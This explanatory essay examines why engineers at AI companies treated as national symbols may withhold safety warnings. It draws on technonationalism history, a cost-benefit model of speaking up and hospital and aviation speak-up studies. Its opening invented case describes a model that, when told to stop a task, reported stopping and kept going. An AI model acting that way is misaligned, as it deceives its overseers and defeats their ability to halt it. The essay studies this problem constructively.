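# Why safety warnings go unspoken when an AI developer becomes a national symbol

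## What it means for a warning to go unspoken, and how national status could matter

Safety silence means withholding a concern about danger. Researchers have studied it in hospitals, aviation and construction. It can also happen at a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including one that a government and the public treat as proof of national strength.

In an invented case, an engineer works at the most admired AI company in her country. The head of government has toured the offices, newspapers compare each new model with those of a foreign competitor, and the company has announced that its next model will be released in three weeks. The engineer reads the results of a safety test. In a small share of runs, after being instructed to stop a task, the model sent a message that it had stopped and carried on. She is not sure what this means, because the test is new and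 may itself be faulty. Finding out would take about a month, so the result is a reason to delay the release. She can write to her manager or wait to see whether somebody else does.

An employee at any company has reasons to hesitate before raising a safety concern, since she could be wrong and would be causing trouble for her colleagues. At a company that has become a national symbol, she may also fear that they will take a request for delay as a sign that she doesn't care whether the country wins. No study has directly tested whether this fear keeps people quiet.

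### Technonationalism and the national symbol

Technonationalism means treating a country's technological success as a measure of its strength, security and standing against rivals. Yoshioka (1984) used the word in *Founding the Technological State*, as a heading for an account of how national security was coming to shape Japanese technology. The Turkish research centre INSAMER traces the word to a later article, "The Rise of Techno-Nationalism", by the American economist Robert Reich in the Atlantic Monthly in 1987.

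Reich's example was Fairchild, an American chipmaker that the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu wanted to buy. Park recounts in *The Review Article on Technonationalism* that the defense secretary, the commerce secretary and the Central Intelligence Agency asked the White House to block the sale, and Fairchild called it off under that pressure. Fairchild supplied parts for military equipment, and officials did not want to depend on Japanese semiconductors. Reich opposed this way of thinking. In May 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported his view in *A Plea to Revamp National Psyche* that many "American" companies were really Japanese-American hybrids, and that new duties on Japanese electronics were a smoke screen.

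The historian David Edgerton went further and attacked the underlying assumptions. Western analysts mostly applied the term to Japan and later China, but in *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) found the same attitude in nearly every country, at much the same time and in much the same form. British, French, German, American and Soviet enthusiasts each thought their own people peculiarly suited to flying. Each claim might persuade on its own, but they contradict each other. He also argued that the economics are wrong, because countries that spend more on research and development have not, as a rule, grown faster. Italy overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research, and the Soviet Union built the largest research workforce in the world without becoming especially innovative. Edgerton explains this by arguing that countries take most of their technology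 from a common international pool and invent only a small part themselves. He allows that the United States after the Second World War may have been an exception, so applying his scepticism to American AI companies requires further argument.

In *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism*, Edgerton (2007) notes in passing that people who question the value of national research risk being accused of not caring if their country ends up like Bulgaria or Paraguay. He is describing policy arguments, not conversations at work, but the same thing can happen to the engineer when she raises a technical doubt and others answer it as a doubt about the country. Edgerton classed technonationalism as an ideology, not a description of policy or reality. Whether it is true hardly matters for the engineer, because her colleagues can make dissent harder simply by believing that the nation's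 future depends on the release date, and she may keep quiet simply because she thinks they believe it.

A national symbol is a company, project or person whose success or failure the public treats as the nation's own. Three things tend to make a company into one:

- State backing, such as public money, government contracts or protection from foreign buyers. This gives officials a stake in the schedule.
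- Public pride, which spreads the embarrassment of a failure well beyond the company.
- A named rival, which turns every delay into ground lost to somebody in particular.

A company can have some of these without the others. Fairchild had official protection and a rival, but Park's account contains no sign of public affection for it. The record-breaking Soviet pilots whom admirers called "Stalin's falcons" had all of them. They were closely associated with Stalin, and Edgerton writes that communists abroad took their flights as evidence that Soviet society was superior. A mechanic with doubts about an engine would have had to think about the political importance of the flight as well.

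### Voice, silence and listening

*Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) reviews 48 articles on "safety voice", the act of speaking up to prevent physical harm from a hazardous situation. An AI model can also do damage without injuring anyone, for instance by helping someone commit fraud, so for AI developers the term has to cover speaking up about any perceived danger in order to prevent harm.

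Safety voice overlaps with what management researchers call employee voice, meaning suggestions that staff choose to make for improving work. Noort and colleagues argue that safety voice differs in several ways. Patients and passers-by can raise safety concerns, as well as employees. The law sometimes requires people to speak up and protects those who do. Silence about a hazard can quickly lead to deaths, whereas unspoken ideas about procedure more often lead to low morale or resignations. Features of the hazard, such as how fast an incident develops, also affect whether people speak. A problem found in AI testing usually develops slowly compared with one in an operating theatre, so the engineer has three weeks in which to raise it or keep putting it off.

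Safety silence requires that a person has a concern to withhold. An engineer who never opened the test results, or who read them and saw nothing odd, is not withholding anything. National pride could plausibly make people less inclined to look for problems in the first place, and a study that counted only withheld concerns would miss that effect.

Safety listening is how people with the power to act respond after someone speaks up. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can speak up, ask questions or admit errors without being punished or humiliated. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. It belongs to a team rather than a whole company, so the engineer may talk freely with the five people at the next desks and still say nothing in a meeting that a ministry official attends.

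Four things can happen to her warning. She may never speak it. She may tell her manager, who softens it or leaves it out of the weekly report, so that it goes no further. The executives may receive it in full, weigh it against the release date and overrule it. Or someone may take it outside the organisation, to a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper. (Whistleblowing is a wider term than the last of these, since it includes disclosure to someone inside the organisation who can act.) One outcome can lead to another. If executives overrule a warning, for example, someone may well take it to a journalist.

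An unspoken warning and one that executives overruled look the same to the public, because in both cases the model is released on time. They need different remedies, since training staff to speak up does not help when executives have already heard the warning. Overruling a warning is also not always a fault, because the warning may be mistaken or the executives may know something the engineer does not.

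The evidence a warning leaves also depends on what happens to it. Executives who overrule a warning leave minutes and emails, and a manager who drops one may leave a draft. An unspoken warning leaves no record unless the person who withheld it admits to it later. Anyone who works from documents will therefore underestimate the share of warnings that people kept to themselves.

### A simple model of the decision

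The following model is an illustration and not a finding. Suppose that a person speaks when

p × h × V > C

where p is the chance that she is right about the danger, h is the chance that someone with power hears her and acts, V is the value she puts on averting the harm, and C is the personal cost she expects from speaking. Two of the terms have some support from research. Earlier reviews of health workers, as Noort and colleagues summarise them, found that people weigh how effective speaking is likely to be (h) against how safe it is for them (C). The same reviews list felt responsibility among the predictors, which is at least a relative of V.

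V and C can both be measured in months of the engineer's salary. Suppose an engineer at an ordinary firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the fault is real and a 30% chance that a warning will bring a delay, and that she would give up 100 months' pay to avert the harm. The left side is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12. She also sees a 25% chance of damage to her career worth 24 months' pay, so C is 0.25 × 24 = 6. She speaks because 12 is greater than 6.

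At the national symbol, executives have promised the date to a minister, so her chance of a hearing falls to 15%. The chance of career damage rises to 40%, and its size to 30 months' pay, because other employers at home may also think her disloyal. The left side is now 6 and C is 12, so she keeps quiet. With these numbers, either the lower chance of a hearing or the greater expected career damage alone would have left her exactly undecided.

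| Setting | p | h | V | p × h × V | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 0.40 | 0.30 | 100 | 12 | 6 | Speaks |
| National symbol, less chance of a hearing and higher cost | 0.40 | 0.15 | 100 | 6 | 12 | Silent |
| National symbol, same but with greater harm at stake | 0.40 | 0.15 | 300 | 18 | 12 | Speaks |

National status can also push her to speak, as the last row shows. If hospitals, ministries and the armed forces will all use the model, a fault in it matters more. Once she values averting the harm at more than 200 months' pay, she speaks despite everything else.

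Every term could move either way. Secrecy might lower p, since she cannot compare findings with outside experts, while a generous state budget for testing might raise it. h could rise, because a government that fears public humiliation has its own reason to listen and can order a delay that no manager would dare propose. V could fall if she thinks a delay would give the lead to a more reckless rival, because she would then subtract that danger from the one she hopes to prevent. C could fall if she is so hard to replace that nobody wants to lose her.

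The chance that the engineer's warning is heard also depends on several people in turn. Suppose that her manager, a director and an executive must each take it seriously before anything happens. If each does so two times in three, the warning gets through about 30% of the time. If each becomes a little more reluctant and does so 53% of the time, the figure drops to about 15%. A small change in each person's behavior therefore halves the number of warnings that get through. Each of them faces a decision similar to the engineer's, and their own career is also at risk.

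The model is a simplification. People do not do this arithmetic, and some speak out of duty even when they expect no result. The model leaves out the consequences of staying silent, such as guilt or legal liability. It also treats the terms as independent, although a warning that looks well founded is more likely to be listened to. Finally, it includes only one engineer, but if ten people have seen the same test, each may wait for the others to speak.

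### Exit, voice and loyalty

The model also assumes that she stays. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman started from the idea that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Managers have a reason to listen to good people who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most go first, and the organisation no longer hears their complaints. Hirschman saw loyalty as an attachment that delays exit and so gives voice more time to work.

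Noort and colleagues, who trace research on employee voice back to this book, summarise it differently, with staying loyal as a third option beside leaving and speaking. At a company that has become a national symbol, a patriotic workforce should produce more warnings if loyalty is an attachment that makes people want to put things right, and fewer if it means staying and putting up with things. Loyal employees may also disagree about what would harm their country most, with an engineer fearing a hidden fault and her colleague a public delay.

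National status can also make it harder to leave. An engineer who leaves a national symbol for the named foreign rival may look like a defector, whereas a move between ordinary competitors is just a change of job. Her threat to leave is therefore less credible and gives her less leverage. Some recent theorists would conclude that she has lost most of her power, since they hold that power comes only from being able to leave easily. Schoppa disagrees in *Taking Voice Seriously*, arguing that limits on exit help to bring about collective action and voice. On that view, engineers who cannot easily leave might press harder from within. However, the debate is about people who depend on public goods, not staff with managers, so applying it to a company is a guess. Even if the engineer resigns, she will still live in a world where the company's model is in use.

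### Why one kind of study is not enough

National status could matter in two ways. It could make a person who sees a danger less likely to speak than the same person would be at a similar company without that status, and it could make a spoken warning less likely to reach someone who acts on it. Nobody can test this cleanly, because that would require taking a set of matched companies, turning a random half of them into objects of national pride, and planting the same alarming result in each.

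Each way of studying unspoken warnings has its own limits. An experimenter can vary a superior's rank or manner and see who speaks, but the participants have no career at stake and face no national attention. Surveys and interviews reach people with real careers. But Noort and colleagues note that speaking up is brief and hard to observe, so researchers mostly ask about it afterwards, and the answers reveal neither behaviour nor its causes. They add that people may overstate how often they speak up, even anonymously, because they feel they ought to seem willing to. Recordings avoid this bias but exist only for a few kinds of work. Inquiries can compel testimony, but governments usually order them after a disaster, so they seldom examine warnings that proved unnecessary. Histories of national projects come closest to the question, but prestige in those projects tends to come with secrecy,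 haste and political punishment, any of which could silence an engineer even without the prestige.

Any effect of national status on safety warnings is also hard to trace because it would be indirect. Noort and colleagues sort the influences on safety voice into the levels of individual, group, institution and external environment. National status belongs to the outermost level and can reach an engineer only through the inner ones, by way of her manager's targets, her team's jokes about the competitor, or her own sense of what she owes. Good evidence would therefore show this link directly, for instance a manager who refused a delay and cited the rival as the reason. A record of engineers who objected freely on a celebrated national project and kept their jobs would count against such an effect.

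## Controlled experiments on speaking up to a superior

Researchers can test whether a superior's manner keeps people quiet by having a senior person, such as a surgeon, act friendly with some participants and curt with others. They stage a hazard, have the senior person give a wrong instruction, and record who objects. They assign participants at random so that both groups have roughly the same mix of timid and outspoken people. If far more people object in one group, the superior's manner is the likely cause. Participants must not know the purpose, because people object more when they know their willingness to object is being tested.

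### Changing the superior's behaviour

*Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 55 medical students. Each student learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it, then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated keyhole operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon followed an encouraging script with 28 students, using lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The surgeon later told every student to cut without burning. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut.

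In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30%). That is a very large effect for a few sentences. Because the groups are small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 points would matter in an operating theatre.

The experiment had no neutral surgeon, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from encouragement rather than discouragement. Inviting questions would help a great deal if most surgeons are more like the curt one, but if most students already object to an ordinary surgeon, the gain would come mainly from stopping the worst behaviour.

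The researchers also did not establish whether the students who cut had noticed the mistake, a criticism made in Mark Noort's thesis, *The Behavioural Nature of Safety Voice* (2020). Students who had forgotten the right order had no concern to withhold. Random assignment should have spread forgetful students evenly across the groups, but students told to save their questions may also have stopped looking for errors, which could explain part of the gap.

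### Training the junior

The alternative to changing superiors is to teach other people to challenge them. One common technique is the two-challenge rule, which Guttman's *The Two Challenge Rule* traces to an army aviation manual. A crew member who sees a colleague do something unsafe challenges them, and does so again if they don't respond. If the colleague still doesn't respond, the crew member may take over the colleague's critical duties.

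A nurse cannot usually take over an operation from a surgeon, so hospitals have changed the rule's last step. In the version in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2013), the person raises the concern calmly, repeats it with more emphasis, and then refers it to someone else, such as a supervisor with authority to intervene. The newsletter pairs the rule with advocacy-inquiry, a way of phrasing the challenge in which the speaker states the facts, says what worries her, and asks how the other person sees it, because he may be right. The engineer from the earlier example would tell her manager that the model carried on after reporting that it had stopped, say she is worried about releasing it, and ask whether he knows of a fault in the test.

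The newsletter adds that the organisation has to adopt the rule as policy. *An approach to speaking up*, guidance from CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, warns against using the rule when there is no time for discussion, for example when a trainee is about to cut a vital structure.

The evidence on whether teaching such techniques works is mixed. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught anaesthesiologists the two-challenge rule and found that they spoke up more in simulated cases. But O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, note that Pian-Smith's team had expected much higher scores because the participants knew they would have opportunities to practise speaking up. Staff on a real ward are not told in advance that such opportunities will arise.

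*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five institutions in Boston, all on a mandatory crisis management course. Before a simulated case, the 35 in the training group attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. The 36 in the control group attended it after the case. According to the trial's registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the workshop covered reasons for speaking up and ways of phrasing a concern, and included role-play, while the control group began with an unrelated session on resuscitation.

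During the case, a surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone inappropriately, and a colleague ordered the wrong treatment for air in a patient's veins. The researchers analysed video of each participant and found no statistically significant difference between the groups in what they did during any of the three events.

A trial this small can miss a useful effect. If training raised the share of people who speak up from 50% to 65%, a trial with groups of 35 and 36 people would miss the increase about three times in four. The trial would very probably have detected a gap as large as the one between the two groups of medical students. It is therefore good evidence against a dramatic benefit from a 50-minute workshop, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

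Afterwards the anaesthesiologists discussed what had held them back. The most common answers included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. They also often said that knowing the other person could make speaking up harder or easier. A workshop can teach people better ways to word a concern, but it does little to reduce the repercussions of raising one.

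Rank did not explain all the silence either. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that participants in both training studies were less likely to speak up to a circulating nurse, who fetches supplies and supports the team from outside the sterile area. They suggest that the anaesthesiologists did not appreciate the nurse's role. But in Raemer's trial the nurse's lapse always involved the speakerphone, so participants may have thought it less important than a sleeping surgeon.

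The two randomised trials suggest that changing how a superior behaves does more to get people to speak up than briefly training the people below. The trials are not directly comparable, because Barzallo Salazar and colleagues tested students with a surgeon in charge of them, while Raemer and colleagues tested experienced doctors, partly with people who were not their superiors. A fairer test would train half the students, have the surgeon encourage half of each group to speak up, and compare the four combinations.

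### People who were worried and said nothing

Noort's thesis also measures whether people are worried, which addresses the problem the surgical experiment left open. It reports twelve experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Eight were in a laboratory and four were online, and most were pilots for four larger laboratory studies.

Participants in the main studies thought they were taking part in research on creativity. They spent five minutes inventing uses for a wooden plank and some blocks, then helped a research assistant try out ideas that supposedly came from an earlier participant. In the final version, one idea was a footbridge. A written note gave the plank's maximum load as 30 kg, although it could hold at least 125 kg. The assistant had the participant lay the plank across two chairs and said she would walk across it. The participant could warn her or let her go ahead. Afterwards,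 participants reported on a questionnaire whether they had been concerned.

In the first study, with 129 people, the danger was sitting on the plank. Of those who read that it could hold only 45 kg, 40% objected, compared with 20% of those who read nothing about a limit. The three later studies also recorded concern:

| Study | What the assistant did | Participants who were concerned | Concerned participants who spoke | Unconcerned participants who spoke |
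|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Sat on the plank (42 kg limit) | 28 of 68 | 12 of 28 (43%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Third | Walked on it (30 kg limit) | 51 of 75 | 26 of 51 (51%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Largest | Walked on it (30 kg limit) | 309 of 392 | 155 of 309 (50%) | 32 of 83 (39%) |

About half of the people who said they were worried let a stranger step onto a plank they had reason to think would break. No career was at stake, and a warning would have taken a few seconds. The figure is rough because the largest study counted unsure people as concerned, and people who kept quiet may have persuaded themselves afterwards that they had never been worried.

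The second and third studies also compared what people did with what they later said they had done. Around one in five misreported it. In the second study, people were clearly more likely to claim falsely that they had spoken up than that they had stayed silent. The third study found the same tendency, but the evidence was weaker. These results support the suspicion of Noort and colleagues that people overstate how often they speak up.

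Outside the surgical experiment, the evidence on the superior's manner is less consistent. In the second study, the assistant signalled to some participants that she would react badly to objections, but this made no significant difference. But in a pilot with 55 people, run by master's students at the London School of Economics, a "closed" leader cut the odds of speaking by about 85%, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 13%.

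The largest study used scripts like the surgeon's. The assistant told some participants that she liked people to share their opinions. She told others to keep their thoughts to themselves and warned that she might reduce their payment if they did not. Encouraged participants objected more often at the earliest stage, when the assistant first proposed the footbridge. They also used, on average, about four more words from a list that Noort had compiled to measure talk about safety. This second result is weak evidence because encouraged participants talked more in general. The list includes ordinary words such as "but", "you" and "would", and scores on it correlated at 0.95 with how much a participant talked.

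Another result is suggestive, though it relies on the same word list and barely reached statistical significance. Among discouraged participants, those who were more worried talked more about safety, while among encouraged participants worry made no clear difference. A discouraging superior may therefore still hear from people who are badly worried but miss milder doubts, which is how the engineer's concern about the puzzling test result would start.

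The same scripts had a far stronger effect on imagined behaviour. In an online study, Noort showed 81 people a video of the plank and asked what they would have done. Encouragement increased the odds of their saying they would have warned the assistant about 25-fold, although the small sample makes that estimate very imprecise. People may well overestimate how much encouragement would embolden them.

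### Newer studies in hospitals

Research from 2024 to 2026 mostly supports the idea that leaders affect whether people speak up, but its designs are weaker. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a short briefing in three Swiss hospitals. At least once during an operation, the surgeon stopped for 30 to 90 seconds, explained its current state, the next steps and any likely problems, and invited questions. The study compared 165 operations before the change with 206 after it. Staff rated, on a seven-point scale, how easily they could have raised an issue. The average rose by 0.37 points for scrub technicians, 0.34 for anaesthesia staff and 0.28 for circulating staff.

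These gains are small, and nobody checked whether staff raised more concerns. Without random assignment, the gains could also have come from something else that changed in the hospitals. Residents, the junior doctors who most resemble the students in the surgical experiment, reported no change. They had already rated speaking up as easy, at about 6 out of 7, so there was little room for improvement.

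*Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* (2026) found a similar pattern in neonatal intensive care. Staff reported voicing more concerns where leaders shared information and invited input. This finding is a correlation, and a team that talks freely may also make its leader more open.

Newer evidence suggests that training can work, despite the result of Raemer's trial. The 2026 review *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* found better communication in eight studies, including greater assertiveness in resuscitation exercises. Those programmes included structured debriefing and targeted feedback, which may explain why they did better than a single workshop. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate, partly because the people scoring the exercises often had information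 about who had been trained.

*The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* (2024) describes another simulation, in which a senior clinician made poor decisions during an obstetric emergency. Junior staff were reluctant to challenge the leader openly and often hinted instead, mainly because the patient was awake and they did not want to alarm her. Some of Noort's participants also hinted. One asked the assistant how heavy she was, and another remarked that the footbridge should be safe for a child. Researchers who count only blunt objections will record some of these people as silent, although a busy superior can easily miss a hint.

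### Applying the results to an AI developer

These experiments used small samples and simulated danger, which limits what they show about hospitals as much as about AI companies. Noort's thesis also includes a study of cockpit recordings, where the danger was real. Other limits matter more when applying the experiments to the engineer.

The hazards in the experiments are immediate and easy to see. Of the 187 people who spoke up in Noort's largest study, 104 did so only once the assistant had said she was about to walk across. At an AI company there may be no such moment. The nearest equivalent is a release date, and by then the company may have spent months preparing. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, asked cancer doctors and nurses how they would respond to various lapses. The share who would speak up ranged from 45% to 96%, and people were least willing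 to mention a colleague's failure to disinfect his hands. This may be partly because any infection would appear later and might never be traced to him, though correcting a colleague's hygiene is also awkward.

The experimenters also decide in advance who is right. The student knows that burning comes before cutting, and the plank's number is written down. The engineer has no such answer, and experienced colleagues may honestly disagree with her about her test result. Uncertainty held back even Raemer's anaesthesiologists, although the researchers had designed the events they faced to be wrong. But the engineer has more time to repeat the test or ask a colleague, and the anaesthesiologists often said that a second opinion made speaking up easier.

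The surgical experiment could measure only missed warnings, because the surgeon's critical instruction was always a mistake. It therefore doesn't show whether students encouraged to speak up would also have objected to more correct instructions. At an AI developer, a false alarm can delay work by a month. That delay may well be worth accepting, but executives cannot judge a manager who encourages people to speak up only by how many more concerns reach them.

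Finally, the person who discourages the objection in these experiments can also undo that discouragement. When the surgeon said that a student's opinion was important, he made objecting seem safer and more likely to work. In the previous section's model, he lowered C and raised h together, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The engineer's manager has less control over both. He can promise not to punish her himself, but he cannot speak for ministers or other employers. She might believe him and still decide that speaking up is pointless.

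The awake patient is the closest these studies come to pressure from outside the team. Her presence made staff soften what they said even though she had no authority over them. An official or a journalist at a company meeting could have a similar effect, and engineers might see their own restraint as discretion rather than fear. Researchers could test part of this by repeating the surgical experiment with the same friendly surgeon for all the students and telling half of them that a government delegation was watching the operation as a showcase of the country's medicine.

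## Surveys and field studies of hospital and airline staff

Unlike the participants in these experiments, hospital staff and airline crew have to keep working with the people they challenge. Most of the evidence about when they speak up comes from surveys.

### More recorded errors in better-led units

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson reported that investigators found more drug errors in hospital units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly. She had expected units with good leaders to make fewer errors. The study covered eight units at two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators checked charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports, looking for drug errors that had harmed patients or could have. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days,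 depending on the unit. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a questionnaire about their unit. The rank correlation between coaching ratings and error rates was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the units fell in exactly the same order on both measures.

The link between better leadership and higher error rates became slightly stronger after allowing for how sick each unit's patients were. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret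 Errors Kill*, managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while those in the closed ones tended to wear business suits.

The way errors came to light also supports Edmondson's explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them, and 0.31 for errors that chart review also turned up. We would expect this difference if good managers mainly affected reporting. But with only eight units, the main correlation could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.95, and the gap between the other two could be chance. Edmondson herself wrote that actual errors were "confounded inextricably with detected errors".

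Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 30%. The first has 16 errors on record and the second has 9, so the first looks almost twice as dangerous although it makes a third fewer errors. Anyone who compares AI developers by the number of safety concerns recorded could be misled in the same way. A government that wants its most admired company to look safe also has a reason to prefer that fewer concerns be recorded.

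Edmondson studied people who admit mistakes. The engineer's position is somewhat different, because the engineer has done nothing wrong. A manager who forgives mistakes easily may still resent someone who asks for a month's delay.

### The psychological safety questionnaire

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees and developed a questionnaire to measure "psychological safety", a term she had not used in the 1996 paper. She began by interviewing staff and sitting in on meetings. One employee told her that people on a management team tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before they said what they thought.

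Edmondson then wrote seven statements, which employees rated from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). They included:

- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues."
- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."
- "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help."

She reversed the scores for negative statements, such as the first and last of these, and averaged the answers within each team. 427 people in 51 teams replied. About 39% of the variation in their scores lay between teams, which supports treating psychological safety as something a team shares. Most of the variation was within teams, however, so two members of the same team may feel quite differently.

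Edmondson asked whether psychologically safer teams did more "learning behaviour", such as asking for feedback and discussing errors. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams when members rated their own learning behaviour, but 35% when managers outside the team rated it. Outsiders see less of what a team does, which may explain part of the drop, but contented teams may also rate themselves well on everything. The two sets of questions also overlap, since one learning item asks whether people often speak up to test assumptions. Edmondson checked that the answers formed two statistically distinct groups, but a team that says it can bring up problems will still tend to say that it speaks up. The 35% figure is therefore more trustworthy, and it is still substantial.

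All seven statements in the standard questionnaire are about the team itself, so a company that has become a national symbol might score well even if outside pressure was silencing its staff.

### Leaders and their deputies

Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, studied whether leaders can make junior staff feel safer. They surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada and received 1,440 replies, a 46% response rate. They focused on "leader inclusiveness", meaning words and actions that invite other people's contributions and show appreciation for them. For example, they asked whether physicians sought input from other professional groups. They argued that inviting contributions achieves little unless the leader also responds constructively.

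The survey supported Nembhard and Edmondson's predictions. Higher-status staff felt safer speaking up, but the gap was smaller where leaders were inclusive. Staff who felt safer were also more engaged in improving the quality of care. However, the ratings of leaders came from the same nurses and therapists who supplied most of the ratings of how safe staff felt speaking up, so staff who liked their leaders may have rated both highly. All the units had also joined a quality improvement programme, so their leaders may have been unusually open to suggestions. Staff who are engaged in quality improvement may still not tell a doctor that he is about to harm a patient.

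The researchers left doctors out when they measured inclusiveness. Earlier research had found that doctors described hospital culture more favourably than nurses did, and that doctors' descriptions varied little from place to place. In the same research, only the nurses' descriptions predicted performance. An AI company that asks its directors how freely engineers can speak may get similarly favourable answers.

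In *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Bienefeld and Grote asked 1,751 airline crew members about past occasions for speaking up. The crew members reported staying silent on half of those occasions, despite decades of training intended to prevent this. Silence was most common among first officers (co-pilots) and pursers (heads of cabin crew). Bienefeld and Grote found that the main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure.

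First officers and pursers are deputies who deal directly with the captain, and perhaps they have more to lose from a quarrel than a flight attendant who seldom enters the cockpit. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent may be the manager who has to take an engineer's concern to a director. If managers are the ones who keep quiet, encouraging engineers to speak up will produce more warnings, but few will reach anyone who can delay a release.

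### Fear, futility and lack of time

People may keep quiet because they fear the consequences of speaking or because they think nothing will change. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014), a review of 26 studies, calls the first factor "perceived safety" and the second "perceived efficacy". In the model from the first section, fear raises C and a sense of futility lowers h.

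Six of the articles they reviewed described worries about other people's reactions, such as reprisals or looking incompetent. Only two described an expectation that nothing would be done. One article described both, because its nurses thought raising a concern carried high risk and little benefit. The larger review by Noort and colleagues similarly had 13 findings on fear of consequences and 5 on futility. These counts depend on what researchers chose to ask about, so they do not show that fear is the stronger influence. High workload was the most frequent entry in that review, with 15 findings. A team three weeks from a release may be too busy to discuss a puzzling test result properly, even if nobody would mind hearing about it.

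Fear and futility need different remedies. Suppose the engineer's company guarantees her job and reputation, so that C falls from 12 months' pay to 1. With a 15% chance of a hearing, the left side of the model is 6, and she now speaks. But if she thinks the chance is only 2%, the left side is 0.4 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.8, and she stays quiet. Protection from punishment does little for someone who believes a minister has already settled the release date. She would need to see an earlier warning lead to a delay, or at least to a serious answer.

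Some surveys now measure fear and futility separately as reasons for silence. Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019), in *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, collected 817 questionnaires at six Swiss hospitals, with separate questions about psychological safety and resignation, the feeling that speaking up is pointless. Fear and resignation may often occur together. The introduction to *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety* cites research in which nurses felt less secure about speaking up than other hospital staff and were also highly resigned. A company that asked only about fear would miss engineers who feel secure but have given up. People may also find it less embarrassing to tell a researcher that speaking up was pointless than to admit they were afraid, which would make futility look more common than it is.

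### Loyalty as a reason to speak

Loyalty to an organisation helped people to speak up in some conditions, according to a survey described in *Psychological Safety of Healthcare Staff* (Kingston, Dowell and Mossburg, 2022), a review published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Hu and Casey (2021) reported the survey in *How and when organization identification promotes safety voice among healthcare professionals*. They questioned 165 staff, most of them without a supervisory role, at an Australian disability care provider with more than 800 employees.

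Hu and Casey studied organisational identification, which roughly means seeing the organisation as part of who you are. They tested whether it made people care more about safety, and whether people who cared more spoke up more. Identification went with greater safety motivation only among staff who thought that management cared about safety. Greater motivation, in turn, went with more speaking up only where psychological safety was low.

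The model offers one explanation for the second condition. When speaking up carries little risk, almost anyone with a concern will mention it, so it hardly matters how strongly they feel. When it is risky, only people who care a lot about preventing the harm will speak up. The result means that, among staff who felt unsafe, the more motivated spoke up more than the less motivated, not that staff who felt unsafe spoke up more than staff who felt secure.

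This is a small study to generalize from. The 165 people were a convenience sample who answered a single questionnaire, and conditional effects like these usually need far more people to estimate well. Speaking up might also make people feel more committed, rather than commitment leading them to speak up. In their review, Noort and colleagues recorded only one finding about identification, so Hu and Casey had little earlier work to build on.

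*Understanding safety culture and safety citizenship*, a larger survey of 1,427 air traffic workers, points in a similar direction. Workers in a better safety culture showed more "safety citizenship", meaning voluntary efforts to manage risk, such as raising concerns. This was partly because of how they saw their colleagues' commitment to the group, and this part of the link was stronger among workers who identified more with their organisation.

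Both surveys suggest that loyalty strengthens whatever the organisation seems to value. If executives at a celebrated AI company visibly care about safety, an engineer who is proud to work there may be the most willing to risk an awkward warning. If they talk only about beating a foreign rival, she may take pride in meeting the release date instead. Neither survey tested the second case, and both concerned loyalty to an employer rather than to a country. Patriotism might give an engineer who thinks little of the company an extra reason to report its faults.

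### How questionnaires count silence

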